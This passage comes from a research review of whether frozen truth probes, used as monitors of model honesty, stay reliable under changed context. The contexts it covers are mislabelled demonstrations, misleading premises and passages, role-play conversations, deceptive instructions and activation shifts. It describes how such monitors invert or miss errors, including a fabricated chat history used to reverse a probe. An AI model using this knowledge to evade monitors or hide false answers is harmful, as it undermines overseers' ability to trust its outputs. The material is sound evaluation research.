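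The test also had two limitations. CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true", so the team scored both options on the test data and kept the better one. Accuracy measured this way can't fall below 50%, which would hide an inversion. The team also usually trained and tested a probe on the same kind of prompt. If they did so here, the probes were refitted, and the result would be little evidence about how a monitor trained on bare questions would behave.

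A later replication trained its probes on clean prompts and applied them to misleading ones. Some of these prompts asked for the incorrect answer, and others mentioned one of the answers just before the question. With one of these prompts, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while the CCS probe's fell only from 81% to 80%. In general, though, prompts that lowered the model's accuracy also lowered the probes' accuracy, usually by less. In the worst case, DeBERTa and its probes all fell below 31% accuracy when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer first, so the probes were inverted. Perhaps the activations changed more because the answer was repeated than because it was false.

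In the same replication, the probe and UnifiedQA disagreed on 24% of clean questions, and the probe was right in only 51% of those cases. Under the most damaging prompt, they disagreed on 70%, and the probe was right in 86% of those cases. Disagreement was therefore good evidence of a false answer only when the prompt had misled the model, and someone monitoring the model wouldn't normally know whether it had.

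*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied disagreements between probes and model answers on ordinary prompts, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Most occurred when the probe or the model had low confidence. The probe was often confidently right while the model was confidently wrong on only one of three datasets. Part of a probe's advantage comes from its training labels. When the team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, the model's answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third. A probe that outperforms a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes the truth but outputs something else.

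### Wrong examples about other questions

The most direct test of demonstrations on a frozen truth probe is in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. The team trained probes on short factual statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They used four kinds of probe:

- logistic regression, the linear probe described at the start;
- a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between true and false;
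- a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average true activation minus the average false one;
- a small neural network.

All four probes read the last token at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

An initial check tested whether the probes were detecting something the model had learned. On statements about animals, every probe reached an AUROC of 1.0. When the model's weights were replaced with random numbers and the probes were retrained, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58.

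They then applied the frozen probes to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They took 50 questions per subject and used each twice, once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, giving 5,700 cases. The prompt contained no demonstrations, five correct ones, or two correct ones followed by three wrong ones. Demonstrations generally improved the AUROC, and the mixed set had nearly the same effect as the fully correct one. The team concludes that the probes score the final question and answer, with the earlier examples serving as context.

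Examples improved calibration less reliably than they improved ranking, with a clear gain only for the SVM probe on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Better ranking without better calibration is a problem for a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score, because the right cut-off may differ between prompts with and without examples.

In another test, the team used a truth probe as a correctness probe. They sampled Llama's own answers to TriviaQA, using 20 demonstrations, and kept those that the SVM probe scored above 0.5. Of all the answers, 55.3% were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were right. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right, so the probe's rejections were useful, but also that about 65% of all wrong answers were accepted. A higher cut-off would have rejected more of them.

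The team also trained probes on MMLU itself, with the same prompts. Although their training prompts matched the intended use, these probes generally had a lower AUROC than the frozen probes trained on simple statements. One possible reason is that Llama hasn't learned many of the MMLU answers, so its activations often wouldn't contain the distinction that the labels mark.

The near-identical effect of wrong examples is encouraging, but the test was mild. The team supplied the MMLU answers, so the experiment does not show whether the wrong examples would have changed Llama's own answers. They might not have, since in the worked example of Bayesian inference, two correct labels and three wrong ones leave the odds of "answer with swapped labels" at only 3 to 99. If the examples didn't mislead Llama, the result doesn't show that the probe resists misleading examples. A stronger test would use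 enough wrong examples to reverse most of Llama's answers and then apply the frozen probe to the same questions.

The choice of layer matters too. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and layer 12 comes just before the range in which Halawi and colleagues found the critical layer of Llama 2 7B. A probe at layer 20 or 25 might behave differently.

### False statements about the question itself

Unlike a demonstration about copper, a false statement about African rivers is relevant to whether the Nile flows through Africa. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how such statements, which they call premises, change a truth probe's score for a later statement.

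One of the two datasets, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions. In a typical prompt, the question is whether New York has its shortest daylight in December or June. The prompt then gives two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and labels each "correct" or "incorrect". The last line is a proposed answer, which the probe scores. True premises labelled "incorrect" resemble mislabelled demonstrations, except that they concern the question being asked.

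The table gives average scores for Llama 2 7B. Each probe is a logistic regression on the layer where it was most accurate. The last row comes from the model's output probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect".

| Source of the score | True premises labelled "correct": right answer / wrong answer | True premises labelled "incorrect": right answer / wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained without premises | 0.78 / 0.24 | 0.59 / 0.41 |
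| Probe trained with premises | 0.92 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Output probabilities | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.49 |

With the false labels, the average gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 0.54 to 0.18 for the first probe, from 0.82 to 0.20 for the second, and from 0.23 to 0.03 for the output probabilities. Both probes lost most of their gap but kept more of it than the output did, and on average they still scored right answers higher than wrong ones. The second probe, which was trained with premises, lost the most in absolute terms. Its training premises were all labelled "correct", so it could not have learned to handle false labels.

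Whether this is a failure depends on what the probe should measure. Someone who accepts for the sake of argument that New York is not in the northern hemisphere should become less sure about December. A probe whose output shifts in the same way would be measuring truth given the context, but detecting false output requires a measure of truth about the world.

The second dataset, SNLI, avoids this conflict because its statements describe a picture that the model can't see. A statement such as "The children are wet" is true or false for the model only in relation to the description in the prompt, so the score should follow that description, but it did so only roughly. The probe trained without premises scored supported statements at 0.67 and contradicted ones at 0.31. When the prompt called the same description incorrect, the scores were 0.71 and 0.28. This change to the prompt should have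 removed or reversed the gap, but the gap grew slightly. Some of the gap may be unrelated to the description, since the wording of SNLI statements often reveals their labels.

Frozen probes also respond to text that should have no effect, which is more troubling. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random letters, then divided the size of the resulting change in score by the size of the change caused by the real premise. For example, if a real premise moves a score from 0.50 to 0.70 and random letters move it from 0.50 to 0.32, the ratio is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. An ideal probe would have a ratio of 0.

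| Logistic regression probe, Llama 2 7B | Random letters | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, trained without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank, trained with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI, trained without premises | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI, trained with premises | 0.57 | 0.72 |

For probes trained on bare statements, gibberish moved the score about as far as a relevant premise did. The ratio ignores direction, so this does not mean that gibberish supported or contradicted the statements. Training probes with premises reduced the effect, probably because those probes had adapted to text in that position, but more than half of it remained.

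Scores can shift this much even though the ranking on MMLU stays stable. If adding examples lowered every score by the same amount, it would change the calibration without changing the ranking, and many true answers could fall below the alarm threshold. This would fit the finding that demonstrations improved ranking more reliably than calibration. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and neither measured whether the shift is the same for every question.

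Schouten and colleagues found no layer in Llama 2 7B where a probe was both better than chance and insensitive to the premises, so reading an early layer to avoid the context's influence would not have worked in that model. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the late layers considerably more sensitive to whether the prompt labelled a premise "correct" or "incorrect". They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

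Another experiment tested whether the truth direction has a causal role. In layers 8–14 of Llama 2 13B, it shifted the activations at each premise's label, and at the full stop after the label, towards "false". The probe's average score then fell by at most about 10 percentage points for answers that the premises supported, and rose for answers that they contradicted. So the model uses an earlier statement's position along this direction when it places a later, related statement. False examples that bear on the question could affect a truth probe in the same way. The experiment measured only the probe's score for the later answer, so it does not show how much the same shift would affect what the model writes.

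### Misleading passages and the model's own answers

Many commercial systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, so false passages are a more common hazard than wrong examples. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) tested three models (Fanar1-9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B) with no passage, an accurate passage and a misleading one. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the misleading passages, which were plausible but false. Each model answered 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, 15 times each in every condition.

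The share of right answers per question clustered near 100% with accurate passages and near zero with misleading ones, and was spread between these extremes without a passage. But the prompt included instructions to use only the facts in the supplied sources, so a model that repeated a false passage was following instructions. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how easily a false passage would mislead a model that was free to use its own knowledge.

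The team measured uncertainty from the logits. For each token of the answer, they computed

uncertainty = K / Σ(logit + 1),

where the sum covers the K highest logits. They call this epistemic uncertainty, although it differs from the mutual information that usually has that name. In their main illustration, they ask Qwen who is the president of the United States. The table applies the formula to the four highest logits for the first token.

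| Context | Start of answer | Four highest logits | Uncertainty | Softmax share of top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Joe" | 30.62, 25.87, 25.75, 20.35 | 0.038 | 0.98 |
| False claim that "Oliver Trump" won in 2024 | "Ol" | 45.28, 32.04, 30.40, 28.60 | 0.029 | 1.00 |
| A remark with no information | "I" (don't know) | 23.25, 21.00, 19.75, 19.00 | 0.046 | 0.87 |

The false claim made the model more certain, and the same happened across the datasets. The team selected questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with a misleading one. In all three models, adding the misleading passage made the uncertainty scores more concentrated at low values. Ideally, uncertainty would have risen, since the passage contradicted something the model could recall. The change was most extreme in Gemma, while Fanar's average moved only modestly. In OpenAI's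 gpt-oss-20B, which the team tested only on Natural Questions, uncertainty stayed fairly stable.

Two features of the analysis probably exaggerate this effect. First, the formula depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them, so adding 10 to every logit in the first row would lower the uncertainty from 0.038 to 0.027 without changing any probability. Second, the comparison included a question only if fewer than 40% of the answers were right after the misleading passage, which left out cases where the model's answers were split between the passage and what it had learned in training. Even so, a monitor that looks for uncertain answers would probably miss many such errors, because the model gives them with high confidence.

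Zhou and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to predict correctness from the hidden states of the generated answers. The table compares the AUROC of the answer's average log-probability with that of a probe on the final token.

| Model | TruthfulQA: log-probability / probe | TriviaQA: log-probability / probe | Mathematics: log-probability / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar | 0.597 / 0.706 | 0.774 / 0.739 | 0.757 / 0.790 |
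| Qwen | 0.591 / 0.794 | 0.774 / 0.812 | 0.635 / 0.703 |
| Gemma | 0.545 / 0.728 | 0.806 / 0.810 | 0.683 / 0.834 |

The probe was much better on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions and about equal on ordinary trivia. Another score built from the logits reached 0.790 for Gemma on TruthfulQA, higher than any probe. The team's preferred probe averages the hidden states of several tokens, but the team tried several sets of tokens and reported the best, so its figures are somewhat optimistic. In the conference version of the paper, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) add that the best probes usually lie in middle layers and that they have no principled way to pick the layer.

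These figures don't resolve the question about misleading passages. The team says its probes capture the changes caused by context, but it tested detection on different datasets, apparently with no passage in the prompt. A false passage might lower a correctness probe's score if the probe registers the conflict with the model's memory, but it might equally raise the score along with the model's certainty if the probe has learned to detect confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that in conversations, a frozen correctness probe's score rose after the user's next message even for answers that stayed wrong, though the pattern was clear in only one of the models tested.

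Correctness probes can also succeed by detecting hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when the test compared answers to different questions, but they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Context changes which questions are hard, so a probe that mostly detects easy questions could still give a question a high score after a false passage has made the model's answer wrong. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the probe's scores for the same question with an accurate passage and with a misleading one.

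### Order and choice of examples

There is even less direct evidence on the order and selection of demonstrations. None of these studies changed only the order, or only the selection, and then applied a truth probe or a correctness probe.

Another part of *Probing the Geometry of Truth* comes closest to testing whether a wrong example does more damage just before the question. It used science questions from SciQ with a supporting passage. One prompt had two correct examples followed by a wrong one (TTF), and another had two wrong ones followed by a correct one (FFT). The prompts differ in both the number of wrong examples and their position, so any difference in results can't be attributed to position alone. The paper's written description also calls the third example in FFT incorrect, which contradicts the label. The paper reports that examples generally improved the probes' ranking here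 as well.

An experiment could isolate the effect of order by presenting the same three examples, two true and one false, in the orders TTF, TFT and FTT. It could isolate the effect of selection by keeping every label correct and changing only the example inputs. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* did this when measuring answers. If the experiment used a truth probe, the final statement or supplied answer would be the same in every prompt, so any change in the probe's score would come from the examples.

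A correctness probe would be harder to test, because reordering the examples can change the model's answer, and the probe's score should change when a right answer becomes wrong. Researchers would therefore have to analyse the questions whose answer stays the same separately from those whose answer changes. A shift in the score when the answer stays the same would show that the examples affect the probe directly. For the questions whose answer changes, researchers could check whether the score follows the change in correctness.

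## Conversation evidence: when a truth probe's reading reverses

A few-shot prompt shows a model how to answer. A conversation can also give the model a character to play, and it adds the model's own earlier replies to the context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that after some conversations, a truth probe ranked false answers on the conversation's topic above true ones, but still ranked answers about general facts correctly.

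### Measuring a reversal

The main model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. The team had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, to balance the yes and no answers. They filtered the questions by hand. Some covered general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others covered the topic of one conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

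For each question, the team put "Yes" into the model's reply once and "No" once, and read the residual stream at that answer token. The probe is a logistic regression, trained on 90% of the general questions and tested on the rest. To track its readings through a conversation, the team computed a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the right answer to question q, a⁻ is the wrong answer, and the sum is over all questions. These invented scores show how one question contributes.

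| Case | Right answer | Wrong answer | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Both scores fall by the same amount | −0.5 | −4.0 | 3.5 |
| The order reverses | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The margin doesn't change when the scores for both answers shift equally. One extreme question can also outweigh several ordinary ones, so the margin can be negative even if most questions haven't reversed. The team therefore also plotted the scores for right and wrong answers separately. After the conversation about consciousness, all the scores shifted towards "false", but the reversal was still clear.

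### Opposite day

The first experiment comes closest to few-shot prompting. A user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply playfully denies that it is opposite day. In the two worked examples that follow, the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

The team first used a probe trained only on questions with no earlier context. The instruction alone greatly reduced the separation between right and wrong answers to new questions, and the two examples then reversed it. A probe that separates ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe's readings and the model's answers changed together.

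This sequence fits the Bayesian account. In the earlier worked example, each mislabelled demonstration tripled the odds of the swapped-label task. If the instruction raised those odds to even, the model would assign the two answers about equal probability. Two demonstrations would then raise the odds to 9 to 1. Two demonstrations could therefore have a large effect after an instruction and very little without one, though these numbers are only illustrative.

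Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect the appropriate answer, which in ordinary chats is nearly always the true one. They trained a second probe on general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelled by the real facts. A probe that detects only the appropriate answer would fail on half of this training data. The team used the second probe for the main conversation experiments, and its readings still reversed.

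### Consciousness and chakras

The team replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was an excerpt from a conversation about a model's consciousness, published in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024). In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Neither conversation included an instruction to give false answers to later questions.

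The margin stayed positive on general facts throughout both conversations but became negative on each conversation's topic. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's answers in each context.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
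| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe's readings again followed Gemma's answers. They stayed correct on general facts, where Gemma was still right 95% of the time, and reversed on the topics where Gemma was mostly or always wrong. This pattern fits a probe that tracks the answer the conversation calls for. Including the opposite-day prompt in the training data had protected the probe against that prompt, but not against other ways of changing the expected answer.

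The match isn't perfect, however. In a later experiment, the margin on general facts shrank while accuracy stayed at 94.8%. The team also tried CCS, which trains a probe without truth labels, and kept the 70 of 100 runs that worked well with no context. After a conversation, many of these probes scored below chance even on general facts, which Gemma still answered correctly, so a probe can fail even when the model's answers haven't changed.

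The difference between topics makes it harder to check a probe used for monitoring. Developers might test the probe by inserting a few general questions into a long chat, and it would pass even if its reading were reversed on the subject under discussion.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The team chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions in these same conversations, which favours stable results on those questions. The question sets may also be small, since the published percentages are consistent with as few as 22 questions on consciousness and 18 on chakras. The labels for the consciousness questions are open to dispute, because they count denials of experience as correct. The team included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are clearer, and it produced the more extreme change in behaviour.

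### The role-play explanation

A reversal could mean that the conversation has changed what the model takes to be true. Lampinen and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the model is playing a role, and that its activations reflect what is true, or right to say, for that character. Tests of the model's outputs can't distinguish these explanations. For example, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated answers or actions after it has taken in more context, but a new role could also cause such a change.

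The best evidence for the role-play explanation comes from a scripted debate between two copies of a language model, one arguing that they are conscious and the other that they are not. As Gemma processed the script, the probe's readings on consciousness began to swing back and forth with the speaker after a few turns. If the accumulating arguments had steadily persuaded the model, the readings would have moved in one direction or settled.

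A correction can also undo much of the change. The team added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user says the model is being evaluated and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticizes what it said earlier. This moved the margin on chakras well back towards the right answers, although it stayed below zero. The same exchange caused the unexplained fall in the margin on general facts.

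When the team repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the readings reversed much as they had in the replay, where Gemma had not written its side. An attacker who can insert a fabricated chat history might therefore cause a reversal without first getting the model to say anything.

Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the readings, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them somewhat more. This suggests that a long text full of false claims isn't enough, and that it matters whether the model has made the claims in its own voice. But the stories also differed from the conversations in subject and number of turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fictional framing.

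Independent work supports the idea that some topics change a model's role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares a model's average activations when it acts as its usual assistant with those when it plays other characters. The difference gives an axis that measures how assistant-like the model currently is. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, three models stayed in the assistant range while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. The latest user message predicted a model's position on this axis (R² of 0.53–0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), which fits the rapid swings in the scripted argument. These results don't show that leaving the assistant role reverses a truth probe, because the axis measures role and not truth.

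The role-play explanation is also hard to distinguish from a simpler one, that the probe detects whichever answer the model expects next, because the character's view and the expected answer are nearly always the same in these conversations. Testing a character who holds one view but states another could distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the reversal need not mean that the network has lost the facts, as Jayabahu argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

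### Layers, size and steering

In Gemma 3 27B, a probe began to separate true from false reliably at about layers 24–26 of 62. The reversal was already present there and persisted in later layers, so it isn't confined to the last layers, which produce the model's choice of words. A developer could not have avoided it by reading an earlier layer, because the probe didn't yet work there.

The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B version changed little. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, though the 4B version may have been worse at using a long context. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B also showed a reversal in the opposite-day conversation. The team couldn't test it on the consciousness questions because it answered only 52.2% of them correctly with no context, about what guessing would give.

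In a separate experiment, the team trained a probe on the token before the answer to predict whether "Yes" was correct. Steering Gemma along the probe's direction with no earlier context made it say "yes" more often on both topics. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, steering still favoured "yes". A steering method that works in one long conversation may therefore not work in another.

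The steering experiment does not show that the reversed readings cause the wrong answers. The main probes read the answer token, after the model has received the answer, while the steering acted one token earlier. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they have not identified the mechanism behind the reversals. They tested few conversations and concepts, and note that asking a question might itself change the model's role.

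### Why other probes stayed stable

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by contrast, prompts with three wrong examples out of five affected the probes almost exactly as prompts with only correct examples did. Depth doesn't explain the difference, because those probes were about 38% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma's reversal appeared about 39% of the way through.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The wrong examples given to Llama were about different questions from the ones tested, and Gemma's readings on unrelated questions did not reverse after its two conversations either. Only the opposite-day prompt reversed readings on unrelated facts, and it contained an explicit instruction to answer falsely.

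Such an instruction can have a large effect without any examples. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97.3% under a neutral instruction to 10.3%, and that of Gemma-2-9B fell from 98.1% to 15.9%. Accuracy fell only to 60.2% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B and was still 92.2% for Mistral-7B, which hardly complied, so size alone does not determine how well a model follows the instruction.

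Long and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into many separate features. The instruction to deceive changed these features most in the early-to-middle layers, while truthful and neutral instructions produced similar features. But they trained new probes for each instruction, to predict the model's output rather than the truth. Such a probe can succeed even if the truth direction has reversed, so these results don't show what would happen to a frozen truth probe.

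A role without an instruction to answer falsely may have much less effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They set up each role with a description or up to 32 first-person biographical questions and answers. They then scored false statements the character would have believed, such as that the aether carries light, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

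Either method slightly raised the probe's scores for the believed falsehoods relative to the others, but both kinds still scored close together, even though the descriptions made the model adopt the character's identity every time. This is evidence against a strong version of the role-play explanation, in which a truth probe's scores always match the character's view. The statements appeared in the user's turn, so the model had not asserted them, but Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing them in the model's turn did not significantly change the results. They also caution that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

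A role can reverse a probe's readings, depending on the probe's training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same system prompt, the opening text that sets the model's role. The table gives AUROC for six of the ten probes they tested. The first two columns of figures differ only in the system prompt.

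| Training data for the probe | Llama 3.3 70B, assistant prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, character prompt | Gemma 3 27B, character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.766 | 0.607 | 0.823 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.976 | 0.885 | 0.668 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.819 | 0.438 | 0.613 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.991 | 0.328 | 0.595 |
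| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.986 | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| Chat statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.900 |

The character prompt turned the "Did you lie?" probe from nearly perfect to inverted in Llama, possibly because a committed flat-earther would deny lying. The prompt barely affected the team's own probe, shown in the last row. That probe's training data included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, with both right and wrong answers labelled according to the real facts. The weak result for plain statements in Llama may partly reflect the change to chat format, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that such a probe transferred to chats only in the model's deeper layers.

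Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy, adding opposite day to their training data, but their probe still reversed on Gemma 3 27B, the model in the last column. One likely reason is that their conversations contained many earlier claims about the topic, including some in the model's own voice, whereas the character prompts described a role without stating the character's beliefs about the facts in question. The two teams also applied their probes to different tokens. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts, so conversation length could matter too.

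### When wrong examples do change the answers

Von Klinski and colleagues also ran a test close to one that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* lacks, in which the prompt contains enough wrong examples to reverse the model's answers. The model plays a game that awards a point for each false answer. In the published example, 14 of the 16 earlier rounds contain false answers. When the team checked, the model always gave the false answer to the final question a higher probability than the true one.

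On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on plain statements still reached an AUROC of 0.956, while one trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell to 0.370. The plain-statement probe scored 0.982 on Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.592 on Gemma 4 31B. So wrong examples can reverse a model's answers without reversing a truth probe's reading, but whether this happens depends on the probe and the model. The test was easier than ordinary few-shot prompting in one respect. Every round stated the correct answer before the model replied, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply agreed with that answer.

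The table sets these tests side by side.

| Test | Model | Request or reward for false answers | Earlier claims about the tested topic | Truth probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, wrong examples | Llama-3.1-8B, no chat training | No | No | Stable |
| Lampinen and colleagues, opposite day, first probe | Gemma 3 27B, chat | Yes | No | Reversed |
| Same team, general facts after a conversation | Gemma 3 27B, chat | No | No | Stable |
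| Same team, the conversation's topic | Gemma 3 27B, chat | No | Yes | Reversed |
| Sturgeon and colleagues, historical characters | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | No | No | Small shift |
| von Klinski and colleagues, scoring game, plain-statement probe | Gemma 3 27B, chat | Yes | Correct answer stated | Stable |

The reversals best match the prompt's instructions and the conversation's topic. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, readings reversed when the prompt asked for false answers or when earlier turns had made claims about the topic, and did not reverse when neither condition held. The scoring game is an exception, perhaps because the answers were stated or because the probe was trained on plain statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also trained its probes on plain statements, whereas Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on a chat model's yes/no answers, which makes truth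 much harder to separate from the expected reply.

Model size probably contributes, because the reversal grew from the 4B to the 12B Gemma. But Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of the Gemma models and hardly shifted when it played historical characters. Chat training may also contribute. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training after pretraining substantially reorganizes how models represent truthfulness and makes flattering agreement with a user's false claims more distinct from other kinds of falsehood. But some chat-trained models showed the reversal and others didn't, so chat training isn't sufficient for it.

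No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. A useful next experiment would give the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 27B the same mislabelled demonstrations, with and without the opposite-day instruction, and test both models with probes trained on plain statements and probes trained on chat answers. If the chat version reversed its answers in both conditions but a probe's reading reversed only with the instruction, the instruction would be affecting the reading in some way other than by changing the answers.

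## Geometric evidence: how context moves the representation

A frozen truth probe can fail in a new context even if the model still separates true statements from false ones as well as before. How the context has moved the activations determines whether the probe fails and whether a new cut-off would fix it. Several teams have measured this movement by comparing activations with and without added text.

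### Four movements

Suppose the residual-stream vector had only two numbers and the probe's score were the sigmoid of the first. With no context, true answers lie at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0). The table shows how four ways of moving these points would affect the frozen probe. To measure accuracy, an answer is labeled true if it scores above 0.5.

| Movement | True answer | False answer | Scores | AUROC | Accuracy | Brier score |
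|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Sideways shift of (0, 5) | (2, 5) | (−2, 5) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Shift along the probe of (3, 0) | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.99, 0.73 | 1 | 50% | 0.27 |
| Shrinking to a quarter | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.62, 0.38 | 1 | 100% | 0.14 |
| Rotation by 120° | (−1, 1.7) | (1, −1.7) | 0.27, 0.73 | 0 | 0% | 0.53 |

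The sideways shift does not affect this probe, so none of the three measures detects it. Only a comparison of the average activations would.

The shift along the probe makes every answer look true. AUROC does not reflect this because the ranking stays the same, but accuracy and the Brier score do, and raising the cut-off to 0.95 corrects the problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar pattern after model updates, with no change of context. AUROC barely changed, but the false-alarm rate at the old cut-off shifted, and a new cut-off restored it.

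Computing AUROC separately for each context can also hide a shift. After a shift of (5, 0), false answers with context would lie at 3, above true answers without context, which lie at 2. AUROC would be 1 within each context but only 0.75 when the two are pooled. A deployed monitor has to handle such a mix of contexts.

Shrinking lowers the probe's confidence without changing the ranking. Here the change shows up only in the Brier score, but it can matter in practice. A monitor that flags scores below 0.2 would catch the false answer at 0.12 but miss it at 0.38.

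The rotation reverses the frozen probe's predictions, while a refitted probe would still classify perfectly. Researchers comparing the two may be using scores from different test items, as Jayabahu notes about one such comparison.

Smaller rotations do much less harm. A rotation by an angle φ multiplies the gap between true and false along the probe by cos φ. If each group were also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, AUROC would start at 0.998 and fall to 0.99 after a rotation of 35°, 0.92 after 60°, 0.77 after 75° and 0.5 at a right angle. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves more generally that a probe transfers between two contexts to the extent that their class directions align, and that it points the wrong way if the alignment is negative.

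*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that further training rotated the direction for harmful requests by up to 35°, but probes from the original models kept a similar AUROC. The probes' cut-offs did not transfer from one dataset to another.

### Movement from irrelevant text

Schouten and colleagues found that random letters could move a truth probe's score about as far as a relevant premise did, but they did not measure whether every statement moved in the same way. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) measured this for a different task, in which Gemma 2 2B labels online comments as toxic, threatening and so on. They compared a basic instruction with prompts they had optimized for the task, and with a control prompt that only added padding of matched length.

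For each prompt, they computed the share of the movement that all comments had in common:

share = |average movement|² / average of |movement|².

The share of movement common to all comments is 1 if every activation moves identically and 0 if the movements cancel out. At layer 6 of 26, it was 0.95 for padding and 0.96–0.98 for the optimized prompts. At layer 18, it was 0.48 for padding and 0.57–0.68 for the optimized prompts. So in early layers, nearly all the movement was a common shift, whether or not the added text was useful. In later layers, much of it differed between comments.

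The common shift seemed to have little effect on the answers. Adding the average shift to the activations at one position recovered only about 2% of the gain from an optimized prompt, no more than adding a random vector of the same length. Transferring each comment's own difference in activations between two optimized prompts at layer 20 closed 83–92% of the gap between the prompts' next-token probabilities.

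Frozen probes trained under the basic instruction still did worse under the optimized prompts. Their F1 scores fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.16–0.73, while refitted probes scored 0.74–0.80. F1 depends on the cut-off, so the drop could come from a shift along the probe, a rotation or both. Padding also made the frozen probes worse, so tests of frozen probes on demonstrations need a padding control, just as tests of answers do.

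### Relevant and conflicting passages

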